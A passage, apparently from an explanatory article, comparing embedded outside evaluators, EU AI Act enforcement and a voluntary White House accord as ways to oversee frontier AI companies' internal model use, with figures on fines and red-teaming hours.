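|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators embedded in the company | Anthropic committed to this on 12 September, and OpenAI promised to match it | Yes, if the company lets them see it | Yes |
| The European Union's AI Act | The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August | Partly | Not without risking a fine |
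| White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors | Six companies signed on 29 September | Possibly, depending on what the auditors may examine | Yes, because it isn't legally binding |

Embedded evaluators would be best placed to see internal use, because they could watch a model before and between releases. Their usefulness would depend heavily on details such as who pays them, whether they may publish without the company's approval, and whether they see failed tests as well as finished reports. If the company can end the arrangement at will, it could do so when the evaluators find a problem.

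Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. That makes the penalty in the choice inequality large, but the powers are too new for anyone to know the chance of detection. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so a model kept for the company's own researchers in California may not be covered.

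Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which calls for an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, so the main penalty for breaking it is embarrassment, which deters companies only if the auditors' findings become public.

Most of the published figures are for time spent. Anthropic says that governments, private organisations and its own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. At an assumed $200 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost $1 million, which a company of Anthropic's size could easily afford.

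An embedded evaluator would probably be a small burden compared with other steps AI companies have taken. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks, and says this has real drawbacks with business customers. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. An embedded evaluator might have caught that attack if the job included watching the company's own tests.
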